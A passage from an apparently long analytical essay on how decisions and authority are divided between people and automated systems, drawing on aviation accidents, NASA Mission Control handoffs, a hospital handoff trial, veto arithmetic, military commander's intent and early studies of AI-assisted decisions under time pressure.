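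About a second after the autopilot disconnected, one of the two co-pilots announced that he had the controls. This was an excellent takeover by the measures used in car experiments, but he then pulled the nose up too far. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The speed readings recovered within about a minute. The crew did not apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was to hold a suitable pitch and engine power. They also did not recognise the stall, although a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

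The handoff gave the pilots authority but little of the information they needed. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the BEA noted that the displays showed the crew no clear message about it. The pilots had to work out why they were flying by hand while already doing it, in the dark and in turbulence, at an altitude where an aircraft responds differently than it does near the ground. The co-pilots had no training in manual handling at high altitude.

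The handoffs between the pilots were poor too. The captain had left to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, and had only implied which co-pilot was in charge. During the stall, the other co-pilot briefly took control, and his colleague took it back almost immediately without saying so. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the co-pilots told him that they had lost control and tried everything, but not what they had tried or that the speed readings had been unreliable. He had to work out from the displays why the aircraft was falling rapidly.

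Other crews had kept control after similar losses of airspeed, so this handoff was difficult but not hopeless. The case is still a strong objection to designs in which a machine works until it can't and then gives a person full control at once. The conditions that make the machine fail, such as bad data and rough weather, also make the situation hardest for a person to understand.

### Who should start a handoff to a machine?

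Inagaki describes three kinds of trigger for automatically handing work from a person to a machine. The system can respond to an event that designers chose in advance, to measurements of the person's state, such as heart rate or pupil size, or to a model that predicts when she will be overloaded. An event is the easiest to detect, but one person may find it overwhelming and another routine. Measurements reflect the individual, but they may show the problem only after her performance has suffered. A model can give earlier warning if it describes her accurately.

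The alternative is to let the person decide when to hand over a task. The laboratory experiments that Inagaki reviews, in which people usually did several jobs at once, gave mixed results. Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) found a benefit when people chose when to automate a tracking task, and Hilburn and colleagues (1993) found a slight disadvantage when the computer started the automation unasked. But Harris and colleagues found in 1993 that tired people made less use of automation they had to switch on themselves, and in 1994 that the computer's choice helped more when workload could change abruptly.

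These results are compatible, because an unrequested change interrupts a person who is coping, while deciding to ask for help adds a task for someone who is tired or overloaded. It seems sensible to let the person call on the machine at any time and to let the machine start by itself only in a few situations that the person can recognise. The evidence is modest, because Inagaki's summaries don't give effect sizes and the participants were doing laboratory tasks.

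A system that changes the allocation automatically must also avoid changing it too often. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. Glenn and colleagues (1994) found no such harm in a flight management task, and reactions were even quicker in part of the work. The switches in the 1995 study followed a fixed timer, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to switches that matched their needs.

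The trigger for a handoff can cause rapid switching. Suppose a system scores a person's workload from 0 to 100, takes over a task when the score rises above 70, and returns it when the score falls below 70. If taking over the task lowers the score by 20 points, a person at 75 falls to 55. The system immediately returns the task, her score goes back to 75, and the cycle repeats. To prevent this, the two limits must be more than 20 points apart. With a return limit of 45, her score would be below 65 when she got the task back, more than 5 points under the takeover limit.

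The machine also has to receive the right instruction. An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, France, in the early 1990s, killing 87 people. According to Inagaki, the pilots meant the autopilot to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but it was in a mode in which their command set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. At a typical approach speed, 3.3 degrees corresponds to 800 or 900 feet a minute, so the aircraft was descending about four times as fast as they intended. The displays contained clues the pilots could have noticed, but a message such as "Ground contact in 2 minutes, 8 miles short of the runway" would have been much harder to miss because it would have stated the consequence of the instruction, not just the number.

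### Shift changes and staff on call

People in control rooms hand decisions to each other every day, usually when there is no emergency. Emily Patterson and David Woods, researchers at Ohio State University, observed 16 shift changes at NASA's Mission Control during Space Shuttle mission STS-76 in March 1996. One problem on the mission continued across shifts. NASA's *STS-76 Mission Summary* reports that a hydraulic system leaked during the ascent. The leak stopped when the system was shut down in orbit, and managers let the mission continue.

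Ohio State University's *Uniting Computers, People at Mission Control* (1998) describes how mission controllers handed over their shifts. The shifts overlapped by an hour, but the controllers talked for only about five minutes of it. The incoming controller first read the logs, then asked intense, open-ended questions, such as what was going on with a particular process. The answers included doubts and unexplained events that a list of readings would not convey. The conversations could be this short because controllers had followed the mission while off duty, checking in periodically to ask about their own systems.

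Some plans would run plants with fewer people on site and call in experts when something goes wrong. An expert who has heard nothing for a week would need to catch up just when everyone else is busiest. In Mission Control, two people were on call each day, one for each 12-hour period, and both had to receive a 15-minute update daily. The updates take half an hour a day between them, plus the time of whoever briefs them, but losing those 15 minutes during an emergency would be much worse.

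In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) compared Mission Control with Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They looked for 21 strategies and found 19 of them in at least one setting. In every setting, people gave the update face to face, and the outgoing person stayed responsible until it was complete. People marked the change visibly, such as by giving up a seat or a headset connection. One ambulance dispatcher called it "almost insulting" to plug in before the outgoing person had handed over responsibility.

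Shuttle controllers also passed on their positions on disputed plans. One outgoing controller thought the crew should turn off the leaking hydraulic unit during re-entry, and explaining this to his replacement prepared him to defend the recommendation if someone reopened the question. When nobody had yet firmly diagnosed a fault in such a unit, the outgoing controller delayed the handoff for several hours. This kept the person who knew most in charge, but it lengthened an already long shift.

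A handoff can also improve a decision, because the incoming person may notice an error that the outgoing one has stopped looking for. In the Shuttle study, eight of 75 questions that incoming controllers asked were meant to detect errors. Asking "Do you know that for sure?" is useful at a shift change, and a machine that receives a decision should perhaps do something similar, such as check the instruction against its own sensors before acting.

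Patterson and colleagues never saw people repeat the information back or go through topics in the same order every time. This is weak evidence against these habits, because the researchers didn't test whether any strategy worked and drew on notes that observers had mostly taken for other purposes.

A hospital trial offers some evidence in their favour. I-PASS is a method for handing over patients, and its name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. The receiver sums up what they have heard, which is a form of repeating it back, and the letters set a fixed order. Starmer and colleagues reported the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014. Nine hospitals introduced the method for trainee doctors caring for children, and researchers compared 10,740 admissions before and after:

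| | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable injuries from care per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable injuries from care per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Spoken handoff per patient | 2.4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable injuries by 30 per cent, or about one fewer injury for every 70 admissions. Handoffs took hardly any longer. Non-preventable injuries did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that preventable injuries fell because the later patients were healthier or because staff had stopped recording harm.

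The trial had no control group, however, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the results don't show that the list of topics alone would help. A ward also differs from a control room, where large displays let an incoming operator see much of the current state at a glance. Still, the trial is much better evidence than observation of what experienced people do, and a fixed order of topics with a summary by the receiver is easy to try elsewhere.

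### Gradual and sudden handoffs

In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose that a highly automated system should consult a human before it reaches its limits, instead of giving up the whole task when it does. Their example is a future air traffic control system in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The best solution is to turn one slightly to the right, but this would take it too near a neighbouring controller's airspace, and the system has no authority to arrange an exception. It therefore asks the human controller early enough that a second-best turn to the left remains possible.

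The controller answers one question, in the terms she already uses to plan traffic, and the system carries out her answer. It also monitors what she is doing to choose a suitable time for the question. This seems far better than giving her two converging aircraft with no explanation. But Nylin and colleagues developed this approach using a single scripted scenario and didn't test it with controllers under pressure. It also requires the system to recognise its limit in advance, which is easy when the limit is a border on a map but was impossible for an autopilot whose speed probes suddenly iced up.

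A gradual handoff divides a task between a human and a machine, so each part must be clearly assigned to one of them. Otherwise, a driver may not brake because they wrongly believe the car is still controlling the brakes. A sudden transfer at least makes it clear who is in charge. It is also unavoidable for a go/no-go decision, since only one choice can take effect.

It is probably best to pass information gradually and authority all at once. Mission Control did this with daily updates and an hour of overlap before one person took over the headset. A sudden transfer can also succeed if the receiver has been following events. In January 2009, a US Airways Airbus hit birds over New York and lost thrust in both engines while the first officer was flying. Within seconds, the captain said "my aircraft" and the first officer replied "your aircraft". The captain landed on the Hudson River about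 three minutes later, and everyone survived. He needed no briefing because he had been watching the same instruments and had seen the birds.

### Should someone who may be too late be the fallback?

Designers may assign a human to take over when the machine fails, even though she will often be too late. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why this arrangement works poorly. Automation deprives people of the practice that keeps them skilled, yet they have to take over in the cases that are too hard for it. In the meantime they have to monitor it, which people do poorly for long periods. Nylin and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Strauch, who found many of these problems still unsolved and raised the possibility that they can't be solved while a human has to step in whenever the automation can't continue.

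If the time calculation shows that a person will usually miss the deadline, naming her as the fallback doesn't make the system safer. It may make the system more dangerous, because designers who count on her have less reason to build a safe automatic response. Liang and colleagues note that too short a warning also complicates liability after a crash, since the cause may be the design rather than the driver's behaviour. Investigators would need the car's records to find out when the warning was given and what the driver could still have done.

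People can rescue cases that no designer foresaw. Nylin and colleagues argue that automation will always meet some unexpected situations, as it did on New Horizons and on the Shuttle with the faulty engine sensors. The people who dealt with those two problems either had time or had been following events closely, so neither case supports relying on someone who is reading a book and has four seconds to respond.

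The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to. A machine should have its own response to use until a person can understand the problem, even if that response is crude. For Air France 447, it might have been to hold pitch and engine power while the displays showed that the airspeed readings disagreed. The aircraft's attitude sensors were still working, and the pilots' procedure called for roughly the same response. Holding pitch and power could have failed in severe turbulence, but it would probably have been better than the pilots' actual inputs.

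After that period, a person should be able to take over, with enough practice and information to do something useful. If no automatic response can keep the system safe for that long, either a human must already be involved or the machine must be limited to a narrower set of conditions. For instance, if a car can't stay safe in heavy rain long enough for its driver to take over, it should alert her to do so before the rain begins, and automatic driving should be unavailable if the rain has already started.

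## Decisions divided among several teams

In many operations, several people or organisations take part in the same decision, and sometimes any one of them can stop it. In a handoff, by contrast, only one decider has authority at a time.

Authority is divided when more than one person holds part of it, so the outcome depends on a rule for combining their answers. For example, a ferry may need both its captain and the harbour master to agree before it leaves port. Information is divided when people know different things, as when the ship's engineer knows that the engine is running hot and the captain doesn't. Labour is divided when one person steers while another watches the radar.

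In *The Possibility of Distributed Decision Making*, Fischhoff and Johnson use the term "distributed decision making" when both information and authority are spread over several people, from military commands to married couples running a household. Divided information and divided authority need different remedies. Once a ship's engineer tells the captain about the engine, they both have that information. But the captain and the harbour master may tell each other everything and still disagree, and then they need a rule for who decides.

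### Consoles, back rooms and voice loops

During Space Shuttle flights, NASA's Mission Control in Houston divided information and labour very finely, but one person, the flight director, was ultimately responsible for all decisions about the Shuttle's operation. *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, by Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods, describes this arrangement based on over 130 hours of observation during four missions and 27 simulations. About sixteen flight controllers shared a "front room", each at a console for one subsystem, such as electrical power, and each supported by specialists in "back rooms". *Voice Loops as Cooperative Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, by Watts, Woods and colleagues, reports that the back rooms had paper charts that updated much more often than the front room's screens, so back-room specialists could spot trends that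 the front-room controller might miss.

These people talked over voice loops, which are audio channels that many people can hear but only some may speak on. A controller usually monitored at least four at once:

- The flight director's loop carried brief reports, recommendations and decisions, and every controller listened to it.
- On the air-to-ground loop, only one controller, usually an astronaut, spoke to the crew.
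- A support loop connected the controller to her own back room for detailed discussion.
- A conference loop stayed silent until a problem affected several subsystems.

Controllers gained most from the loops by listening. In one simulation, a mechanical systems controller saw her data change abruptly. She then heard the electrical controller tell the flight director that a power line had failed, which explained her readings. The electrical controller didn't have to know that she needed this information. Controllers also listened to a colleague's support loop before calling, to judge whether it was a bad time to interrupt. Patterson and colleagues did not compare voice loops with another system, so they could explain how the loops helped but not measure by how much.

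Teams that communicate well can still take days to diagnose a problem, which is impossible when they have ten seconds to decide. On mission STS-62, the pressure in a fuel pump rose higher than expected, and five attempts to correct it gave unexpected and contradictory results. Over several days, controllers and engineers came up with nineteen possible explanations, including a fuel leak that could have started a fire during re-entry. They settled on a harmless one, that water in the fuel line had frozen and thawed.

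Authority also moved between groups before a launch. SpaceRef reports that a Mission Management Team took over one or two days before liftoff and reviewed any unresolved issues. Those it couldn't settle went to a meeting 12 hours before launch. If any were still unresolved after that meeting, NASA did not fuel the rocket.

### The arithmetic of a poll

A go/no-go poll gathers information from several teams, but it divides authority among them only if their answers are binding. Each controller has a veto if a single "no-go" always stops the operation, but only an advisory role if the flight director may overrule it.

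Suppose ten consoles take part. When nothing is wrong, each says "no-go" by mistake 1 per cent of the time. When there is a real fault, each catches it 50 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the results depend heavily on how many "no-go" answers it takes to stop:

| "No-go" answers needed to stop | False stops | Missed stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
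| 3 | 0.01% | 5.5% |
| 6 (a majority) | Almost none | 62% |
| 10 (all) | Almost none | 99.9% |

Under the one-veto rule, a false stop happens unless all ten consoles correctly report "go", so its probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A missed stop happens only if all ten fail to detect the fault, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

Requiring two "no-go" answers prevents most of the false stops and still catches nearly 99 per cent of faults. If one launch in 100 has a real fault, the single veto is better only if a missed stop is more than about 930 times as bad as a false one. That may well be true when a false stop delays the launch by a day and a missed stop kills the crew.

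Each extra veto brings less benefit than the last. Adding an automatic monitor with a veto and the same error rates as a console raises false stops from 9.6 to 10.5 per cent, but lowers missed stops only from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. People who get used to needless stops may also start to treat a "no-go" as something to argue against.

### Why ten opinions may be worth only one

The figures are based on every console having its own chance of catching every fault, which isn't true of specialist consoles. If only the electrical console can see a particular fault, the chance of missing it is 50 per cent however many others take part, and teams would almost always miss it under a rule requiring two "no-go" answers. This is a good reason to give each specialist a veto.

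Consoles monitoring the same problem may depend on the same data. Suppose a faulty sensor hides one fault in five from every console. Each console must then catch 62.5 per cent of the other faults to keep its overall success rate at 50 per cent. If any one console can veto, the ten consoles together now miss 20 per cent of all faults instead of 0.1 per cent. Adding another ten consoles would barely help, but adding one independent sensor might help more.

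When several teams accept the same mistaken explanation, the result can be as harmful as when they rely on the same faulty sensor. Landon's *Emergency Response Coordination in Space* discusses the July 2013 spacewalk outside the International Space Station on which astronaut Luca Parmitano nearly drowned in his suit. A week earlier, the crew had found water in his helmet after another spacewalk. NASA's investigation concluded that the team had too readily blamed a leaking drink bag for that water, which came from the suit's cooling system. Many experts were involved, but because they accepted the same explanation, their agreement added little evidence for it.

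Social pressure affects controllers who have noticed a possible fault but are unsure. In a spoken poll, the tenth controller has heard nine colleagues say "go". If controllers who notice a fault speak up only half the time, each console's chance of catching it falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the ten together miss 5.6 per cent of faults, over 50 times as many as if they always spoke up. Collecting written answers before anyone speaks would reduce this pressure but also prevent controllers from learning from each other. They should probably discuss the evidence openly, then record their own judgments before the poll.

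### STS-76: a leak that many people examined

Watts-Perotti and Woods (2009), in *Cooperative Advocacy*, compare how NASA handled problems on two Shuttle missions. In their account, groups with different concerns challenged and broadened the analysis on STS-76 in 1996, but on STS-107 in 2003 the groups were too fragmented to do so.

On STS-76, successive shifts of controllers dealt with a hydraulic leak. A back-room specialist noticed it as the Shuttle climbed to orbit. He and the front-room controller estimated the leak rate separately, then compared their answers, which put the rate at 0.3 to 0.6 per cent a minute, below the limit of 1 per cent a minute for aborting the ascent. Everyone on the voice loop heard the controller report the leak to the flight director, and the ascent continued.

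The controller first recommended cutting the mission from seven days to three. Many of his colleagues immediately began listening to his support loop, which gave them more time to work out what a shorter mission would mean for their own subsystems before the flight director asked. NASA had to weigh the leak against the Shuttle's planned docking with the Russian space station Mir, where it would leave the astronaut Shannon Lucid for five months along with more than 5,000 pounds of supplies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Atlantis to Dock With Mir Despite Steering Fluid Leak*. After the leak stopped, managers concluded that the system would remain stable and kept the full-length mission.

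Watts-Perotti and Woods call this approach cooperative advocacy. Each group argues for its own concern, and someone brings the arguments together. They think it reduces "premature narrowing", in which people settle on one explanation or plan before considering the alternatives. On STS-76, the people responsible for the hydraulics had a reason to want a short flight, while others could explain what would be lost, so the flight director could hear both sides without either group having to be neutral.

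### STS-107: a debris strike treated as a side issue

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the Shuttle Columbia lifted off on STS-107, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day. The group set up to assess the damage wanted images of the wing in orbit, which the US military might have been able to take. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, engineers made three separate requests for images, and none succeeded.

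Columbia's management team had the authority to pursue the images, but it treated foam mainly as a maintenance problem to fix between flights. The worried engineers lacked that authority, and their requests went through several channels. When the team's chair asked who needed the images, she could not find anyone who had made a formal request, and the effort ended. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the Shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

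The investigators found that the engineers were expected to prove that the situation was unsafe, as had happened before Challenger's last launch. This was especially hard because they needed the images to prove it. The Diaz Team, which reviewed the lessons from the accident for NASA, recommended treating an anomaly as a problem until someone shows otherwise. It also called for managers to consider minority views, and for everyone to understand who has responsibility and authority.

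Two cases can't show how much difference cooperative advocacy makes, although the contrast is persuasive. Watts-Perotti and Woods knew how both flights had ended, so hindsight may have influenced which features seemed important. The problems were also very different. The leak appeared in live data during the ascent, and controllers could compare it with a numerical limit, whereas the foam strike produced no clear warning on their screens. The leak stopped when the hydraulic system was shut down, so STS-76 might have ended safely even with a poorer discussion. Images of Columbia's wing might not have saved the crew, since a rescue or repair would have been very difficult.

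The two cases do show how a serious concern raised by capable engineers can fail to reach the people who could act on it. *Functionally distributed coordination during anomaly response in space shuttle mission control* (Watts, Woods and Patterson, 1996), an earlier paper by the same research group, also found that separate specialist teams made the response less prone to fixation on one idea but created new problems. This finding fits the later comparison but is hardly independent support for it.

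### When two parties must agree

On 26 September 1983, a fire broke out under a Soyuz rocket at Baikonur, in Soviet Kazakhstan, shortly before liftoff, with cosmonauts Vladimir Titov and Gennady Strekalov on board. They could not fire the escape rocket themselves, and the flames had burned through control cables. Two operators in separate rooms therefore had to send the command by radio, pressing buttons within about five seconds of each other. Accounts differ on the exact timing, but organising the command took at least several seconds. The escape rocket pulled the capsule clear just before the booster exploded, and both men survived.

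Requiring two people to agree protects against a mistaken command. The Soviet programme had reason to guard against one, because in December 1966 the escape rocket of an uncrewed Soyuz had fired after an aborted launch, starting a fire that killed at least one person on the ground. But the requirement also makes it more likely that a necessary command will not be sent in time. Suppose each operator has an independent 90 per cent chance of pressing the button in time. The command is then sent in 81 per cent of cases if both must press, compared with 99 per cent if either press is enough.

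The same countdown could have used both rules. Requiring two operators makes sense while technicians are working near the rocket, because accidentally firing the escape system may kill them. Once the pad is clear, one operator should be enough. A needless escape wastes a rocket and gives the crew a violent ride that may injure them, but that is much better than leaving them on a burning rocket.

NASA and Boeing had months to decide how to bring the crew of Boeing's Starliner test flight home, but they disagreed. Starliner took two NASA astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. Several of its thrusters failed during the approach, and it leaked helium. Boeing, which had built the spacecraft, argued that it could bring the astronauts home safely. NASA was responsible for the astronauts and was not satisfied that engineers understood the thruster problem. In August, NASA decided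 to bring Starliner back empty. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

One safe landing does not show that Boeing was right, any more than one successful Autoland flight shows that Autoland is reliable. NASA published its investigation in February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. It blamed leadership mistakes and a breakdown in culture as well as hardware failures and inadequate testing. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced technical decisions, and that disagreements over the astronauts' return had led to unprofessional conduct.

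NASA's final authority over the return prevented a deadlock, but it did not make the preceding months of shared work go well. An organisation with final authority can still be under pressure to accept its partner's optimism. A contract that divides decisions this way should specify before the flight who decides if the parties disagree and what evidence would be enough to put people on board.

### Commander's intent

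A leader can also divide a decision by setting the goal and letting people elsewhere choose how to achieve it. Armies do this with a statement of "commander's intent", which explains an operation's purpose so that subordinates can adapt when the plan no longer fits. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested how well this approach works.

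Four US Army battalion commanders and their staffs wrote orders for a simulated operation, including a statement of intent. Sixteen company commanders, four from each battalion, received these orders, wrote their own and briefed them back. A researcher then invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, the enemy blocked a company's mission, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's wider purpose. In the other, the company succeeded with unexpected ease and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders first said what they expected their subordinates to do. The company commanders then thought aloud on video as they decided, and the battalion commanders judged the answers.

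The battalion commanders counted 17 of the 32 episodes, or 53 per cent, as matches. Shattuck and Woods rejected six of the 17. In three, the company commander had misread the situation and chosen the expected action by coincidence. In the other three, the action differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander had accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34 per cent of the episodes.

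In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, Shattuck reports that company commanders who matched the battalion commander's intent usually began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the statement of intent and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who failed generally didn't refer to the statement. Some stuck to their assigned mission although events elsewhere threatened the whole operation, others waited for more information, and one ordered a move for which there wasn't enough time. Some commanders also disagreed about the meaning of standard terms such as "delay". How long they had served under the battalion commander, from a week to 21 months, made no clear difference.

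The 34 per cent measures agreement with the battalion commander, and a company commander who gave a different answer may sometimes have had the better idea. The sample was also small, with 32 episodes from only four battalions. Still, even by the more generous count, almost half the responses differed from what the battalion commander expected, although these were trained officers in the same army who had just discussed the plan together.

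### Writing instructions for a machine

A machine that works out of contact has much the same problem as a company commander. Shattuck and Woods found that statements of intent often described a detailed path to the goal, which was little use once something blocked that path. They recommend describing the desired end state and the limits within which a subordinate may look for another way to reach it.

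Suppose a supervisor sends a robot to inspect six valves in a chemical plant. "Inspect valves 1 to 6 in order, then return" is clear, but if a fallen pallet blocks the way to valve 3, the robot may wait there all afternoon. A better instruction would be:

> Find out by 18:00 whether any of the six valves is leaking, because pumping starts then. Use any route except the loading bay, and do not touch the valves. By 17:30, report any valve you cannot check. Pumping will not start until a person has checked it.

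This gives the purpose, deadline, limits and default. The reason for the deadline would help a human inspector judge what matters if something unexpected happened. A robot that runs on handwritten rules can use that reason only if engineers have encoded it, for example as a rule that gives priority to unchecked valves as 17:30 approaches.

Instructions often contain goals that can conflict. The Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* gives the example of an order to take a hill without losing any soldiers, and advises commanders to rank their priorities strictly. A strict ranking removes the ambiguity, but a machine might follow it too literally. If speed ranks above battery life, a robot may drain its battery to arrive one second earlier. A limit, such as "keep at least 20 per cent of the battery for the return", would work better, with a ranking to settle any remaining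 conflicts.

Shattuck and Woods also suggest checking that subordinates understand the intent by asking what they would do in hypothetical situations. This is easier with a machine because engineers can run it through thousands of cases, though the supervisor still has to decide the right answer in each. The number of cases matters because even if a machine matched its supervisor in all of 32 randomly chosen cases, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 91 per cent. Agreement with one supervisor also wouldn't show whether that supervisor's answers were good.

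### Giving the crew more authority when messages are slow

NASA has tested how message delays affect the division of work between astronauts and the ground. *Autonomous Mission Operations* (Frank et al., 2013) reports one set of simulations, in which crews in a mock deep-space habitat carried out routine tasks and dealt with equipment failures and medical emergencies, supported by a team of flight controllers. The one-way delays were 1.2 to 5 seconds to represent the Moon, 50 seconds for a nearby asteroid and 300 seconds for Mars. In some runs, the teams worked much as they do on the International Space Station, while in others they had text messaging, new communication rules and software to help with procedures and alarms.

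Crews and controllers generally reported a higher workload as the delay grew. The new tools reduced workload and made coordination easier. When the delay rose from 50 to 300 seconds, the crews' workload increased with present-day methods but stayed level or fell with the new tools. Perhaps crews with the new tools stopped trying to hold a conversation once a reply took ten minutes, and worked on their own instead. These results are preliminary and based on the participants' own ratings, and a lower workload doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

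Kintz and colleagues (2016) studied communication delays on the space station. Three astronauts and 18 support staff performed tasks during a 166-day mission, some with normal communication and some with a 50-second delay each way. The delay reduced the crew's reported well-being and the quality of communication, and increased individual stress. In interviews, the astronauts described more trouble when tasks needed a lot of discussion and when they had little freedom to act alone. Three astronauts are too few to support firm conclusions, but the result suggests that a modest delay can create problems of its own, because people still try to work together as if there were no delay.

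In a later demonstration on the station, astronauts took over a water-quality analyser and some support computers from ground control and managed them largely by themselves. These were sensible systems to start with, since a mistake would rarely have endangered anyone within minutes. However, the demonstration provides little evidence about whether a crew could manage a failing life-support system without help.

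### A map of who decides

When a mission has several crews and vehicles working at once, planners need to know before it starts who will make which decisions. In *Control Authority Network Analysis Applied to Lunar Outpost Deployment*, Alemany, Morse and Easter (2007) proposed a method for this for Constellation, a NASA programme to return people to the Moon that the US government cancelled in 2010. Their "control authority architecture" is a set of rules for who or what makes each decision in each phase of a mission, and when that authority passes to another person or system.

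They split each decision into seven steps: sensing the information, summarising it, analysing it, deciding, confirming the decision, sending the command and carrying it out. A human or a computer, on Earth or in space, can perform most of these. For each possible route through the steps, a model estimates the chance of a correct decision in the time available. The analysts then select a main route and several backups for every decision in the mission. The main options were:

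| Option | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| Ground crew | Computers on Earth analyse the data and people on Earth decide |
| Flight crew | The onboard computer analyses the data and the astronauts decide |
| No computer | Astronauts report what they observe, and people on Earth analyse it and decide |
| Computer only | The onboard computer proposes a decision and the astronauts confirm it |

The label "computer only" is misleading, because a human still has to confirm the decision.

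In the model, the best decision-making route depended on the time available. For designing a new plan to return to Earth, a slow route could be the most accurate with plenty of time but the worst with little. Choosing the best route for each decision also gave a lower risk of losing the crew than using one route throughout.

The model is most useful when a team is overloaded. Alemany and colleagues imagined three decisions arising at once: checking the course of a spacecraft bound for the Moon, diagnosing faulty equipment on a moonwalk, and choosing a rover's path. The ground crew could make each decision well on its own, but when all three came together, it handled the most urgent and had too little capacity left for the other two. Transferring those two decisions to their backups raised the chance of getting all three right, even though the backups were not the first choice for any of them.

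Alemany and colleagues acknowledge that the figures behind these results are placeholders. They chose the numbers mostly to reflect how they expected people and computers to compare, and even the units of time are arbitrary. The model favours humans for unusual problems partly because the researchers assumed that humans are better with incomplete information. It also leaves out the drawbacks of transferring authority too often. NASA could use the method to find out whether a plan relies on the same people for three urgent decisions, but not to measure how safe the plan is.

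The model includes the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, so a crew that has left a rover under its computer's control for six months counts as a weaker backup. To keep people in practice, planners may therefore want them to make some decisions that a computer would make slightly better.

### Central or local authority?

A central decision-maker can see how a choice affects everyone. On shuttle mission STS-76, the hydraulics controller could judge a hydraulic leak, but the flight director also had to consider every other subsystem and the plans for Mir. Central authority also makes coordination easier. Shattuck and Woods warn that local decisions that are each reasonable in isolation can interact and prevent the whole system from reaching its goal.

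Someone on site has direct information and needn't wait for an answer. To make the decision, a remote supervisor must first get an explanation from people who are then at their busiest. A supervisor who tries to run every local task can also lose sight of the overall goal and, as in the Constellation model, may have too many decisions to make at once.

Neither central nor local control is reliably safer. Central managers failed to recognise the danger to Columbia, while company commanders who were free to adapt often chose something their superiors did not want. It seems best to start with how much time is available. If there isn't time to ask the centre and get an answer, the local person or machine needs the authority to decide. When there is time, the centre should decide matters that affect several teams, and should have to listen to anyone who sees a danger.

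The decision to stop can usually be left to fewer people than the decision to start. A technician who sees a colleague beside a rocket engine should be able to stop the test without consulting anyone. This works less well when one team endangers another by stopping, as when a vehicle brakes suddenly in the middle of a convoy. In such cases, the teams need to agree beforehand what the others will do if one stops.

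Decisions about a failing power unit on the International Space Station were divided among several teams. For *Complex collaborative problem-solving processes in mission control* (2014), Fiore, Wiltshire and colleagues interviewed seven people who had worked on the problem. A management team set the station's priorities, a flight director was responsible for planning and integrating the work, and engineers elsewhere helped with troubleshooting. About half of the 1,227 passages the researchers classified were about people building knowledge together. The interviewees were recalling past events, so this share measures how they described the work rather than how they spent their time.

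They had also prepared for a power failure before they could finish. One interviewee recalled a plan for the astronauts to follow if all the lights went out. The crew would carry out a few urgent steps themselves, then wait for controllers on the ground, who had more information and more time, to send the commands that would restore the station's systems.

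## Learned models as advisers and deciders

A safety officer can read every rule in a rocket's autonomous destruct system before the flight, but nobody can read a learned model in the same way. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, often billions, until the model's outputs fit the examples. No single number corresponds to a rule such as "destroy the rocket if its impact point is within 5 km of the shore". The people who approve the model therefore have to judge it mainly by its behaviour in tests. Retraining a model to correct one error may also alter unrelated decisions, whereas an engineer who changes one written limit can work out which decisions will change.

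The tests may contain few of the cases that matter most. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies of people working with software agents, lists difficulty with unfamiliar inputs among the agents' weaknesses, and anomalies tend to be unfamiliar. Suppose a model makes the wrong choice in 1 per cent of familiar cases and 40 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If 1 test case in 100 is unfamiliar, the model will fail about 1.4 per cent of its tests, but if half of all emergencies are unfamiliar, it will fail in over 20 per cent of them. Running three copies and taking a vote protects a destruct system against random processor errors, but it would not help here because identical copies make the same mistakes.

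People also do worse in unfamiliar conditions, as the crew of Air France 447 did. But a confused person often knows it and can ask for help or choose the cautious option, whereas a model may give a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Advice in a hurry

A model that only advises leaves the decision with a person, who may catch its mistakes. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested how well people catch such mistakes when they are short of time.

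The participants were members of the US public who acted as doctors to imaginary aliens in an online task. Each alien had symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1 point, a correct but weaker one scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a weaker one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, so it would have averaged 0.70 points alone. Each recommendation came with a short explanation that participants could check.

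One group got no advice, a second saw it with the question, and a third saw it only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. A fourth group got a random mixture of all three. Clocks on the screen created time pressure. One suggested a limit of 60 seconds per alien, but people could still answer after it ran out.

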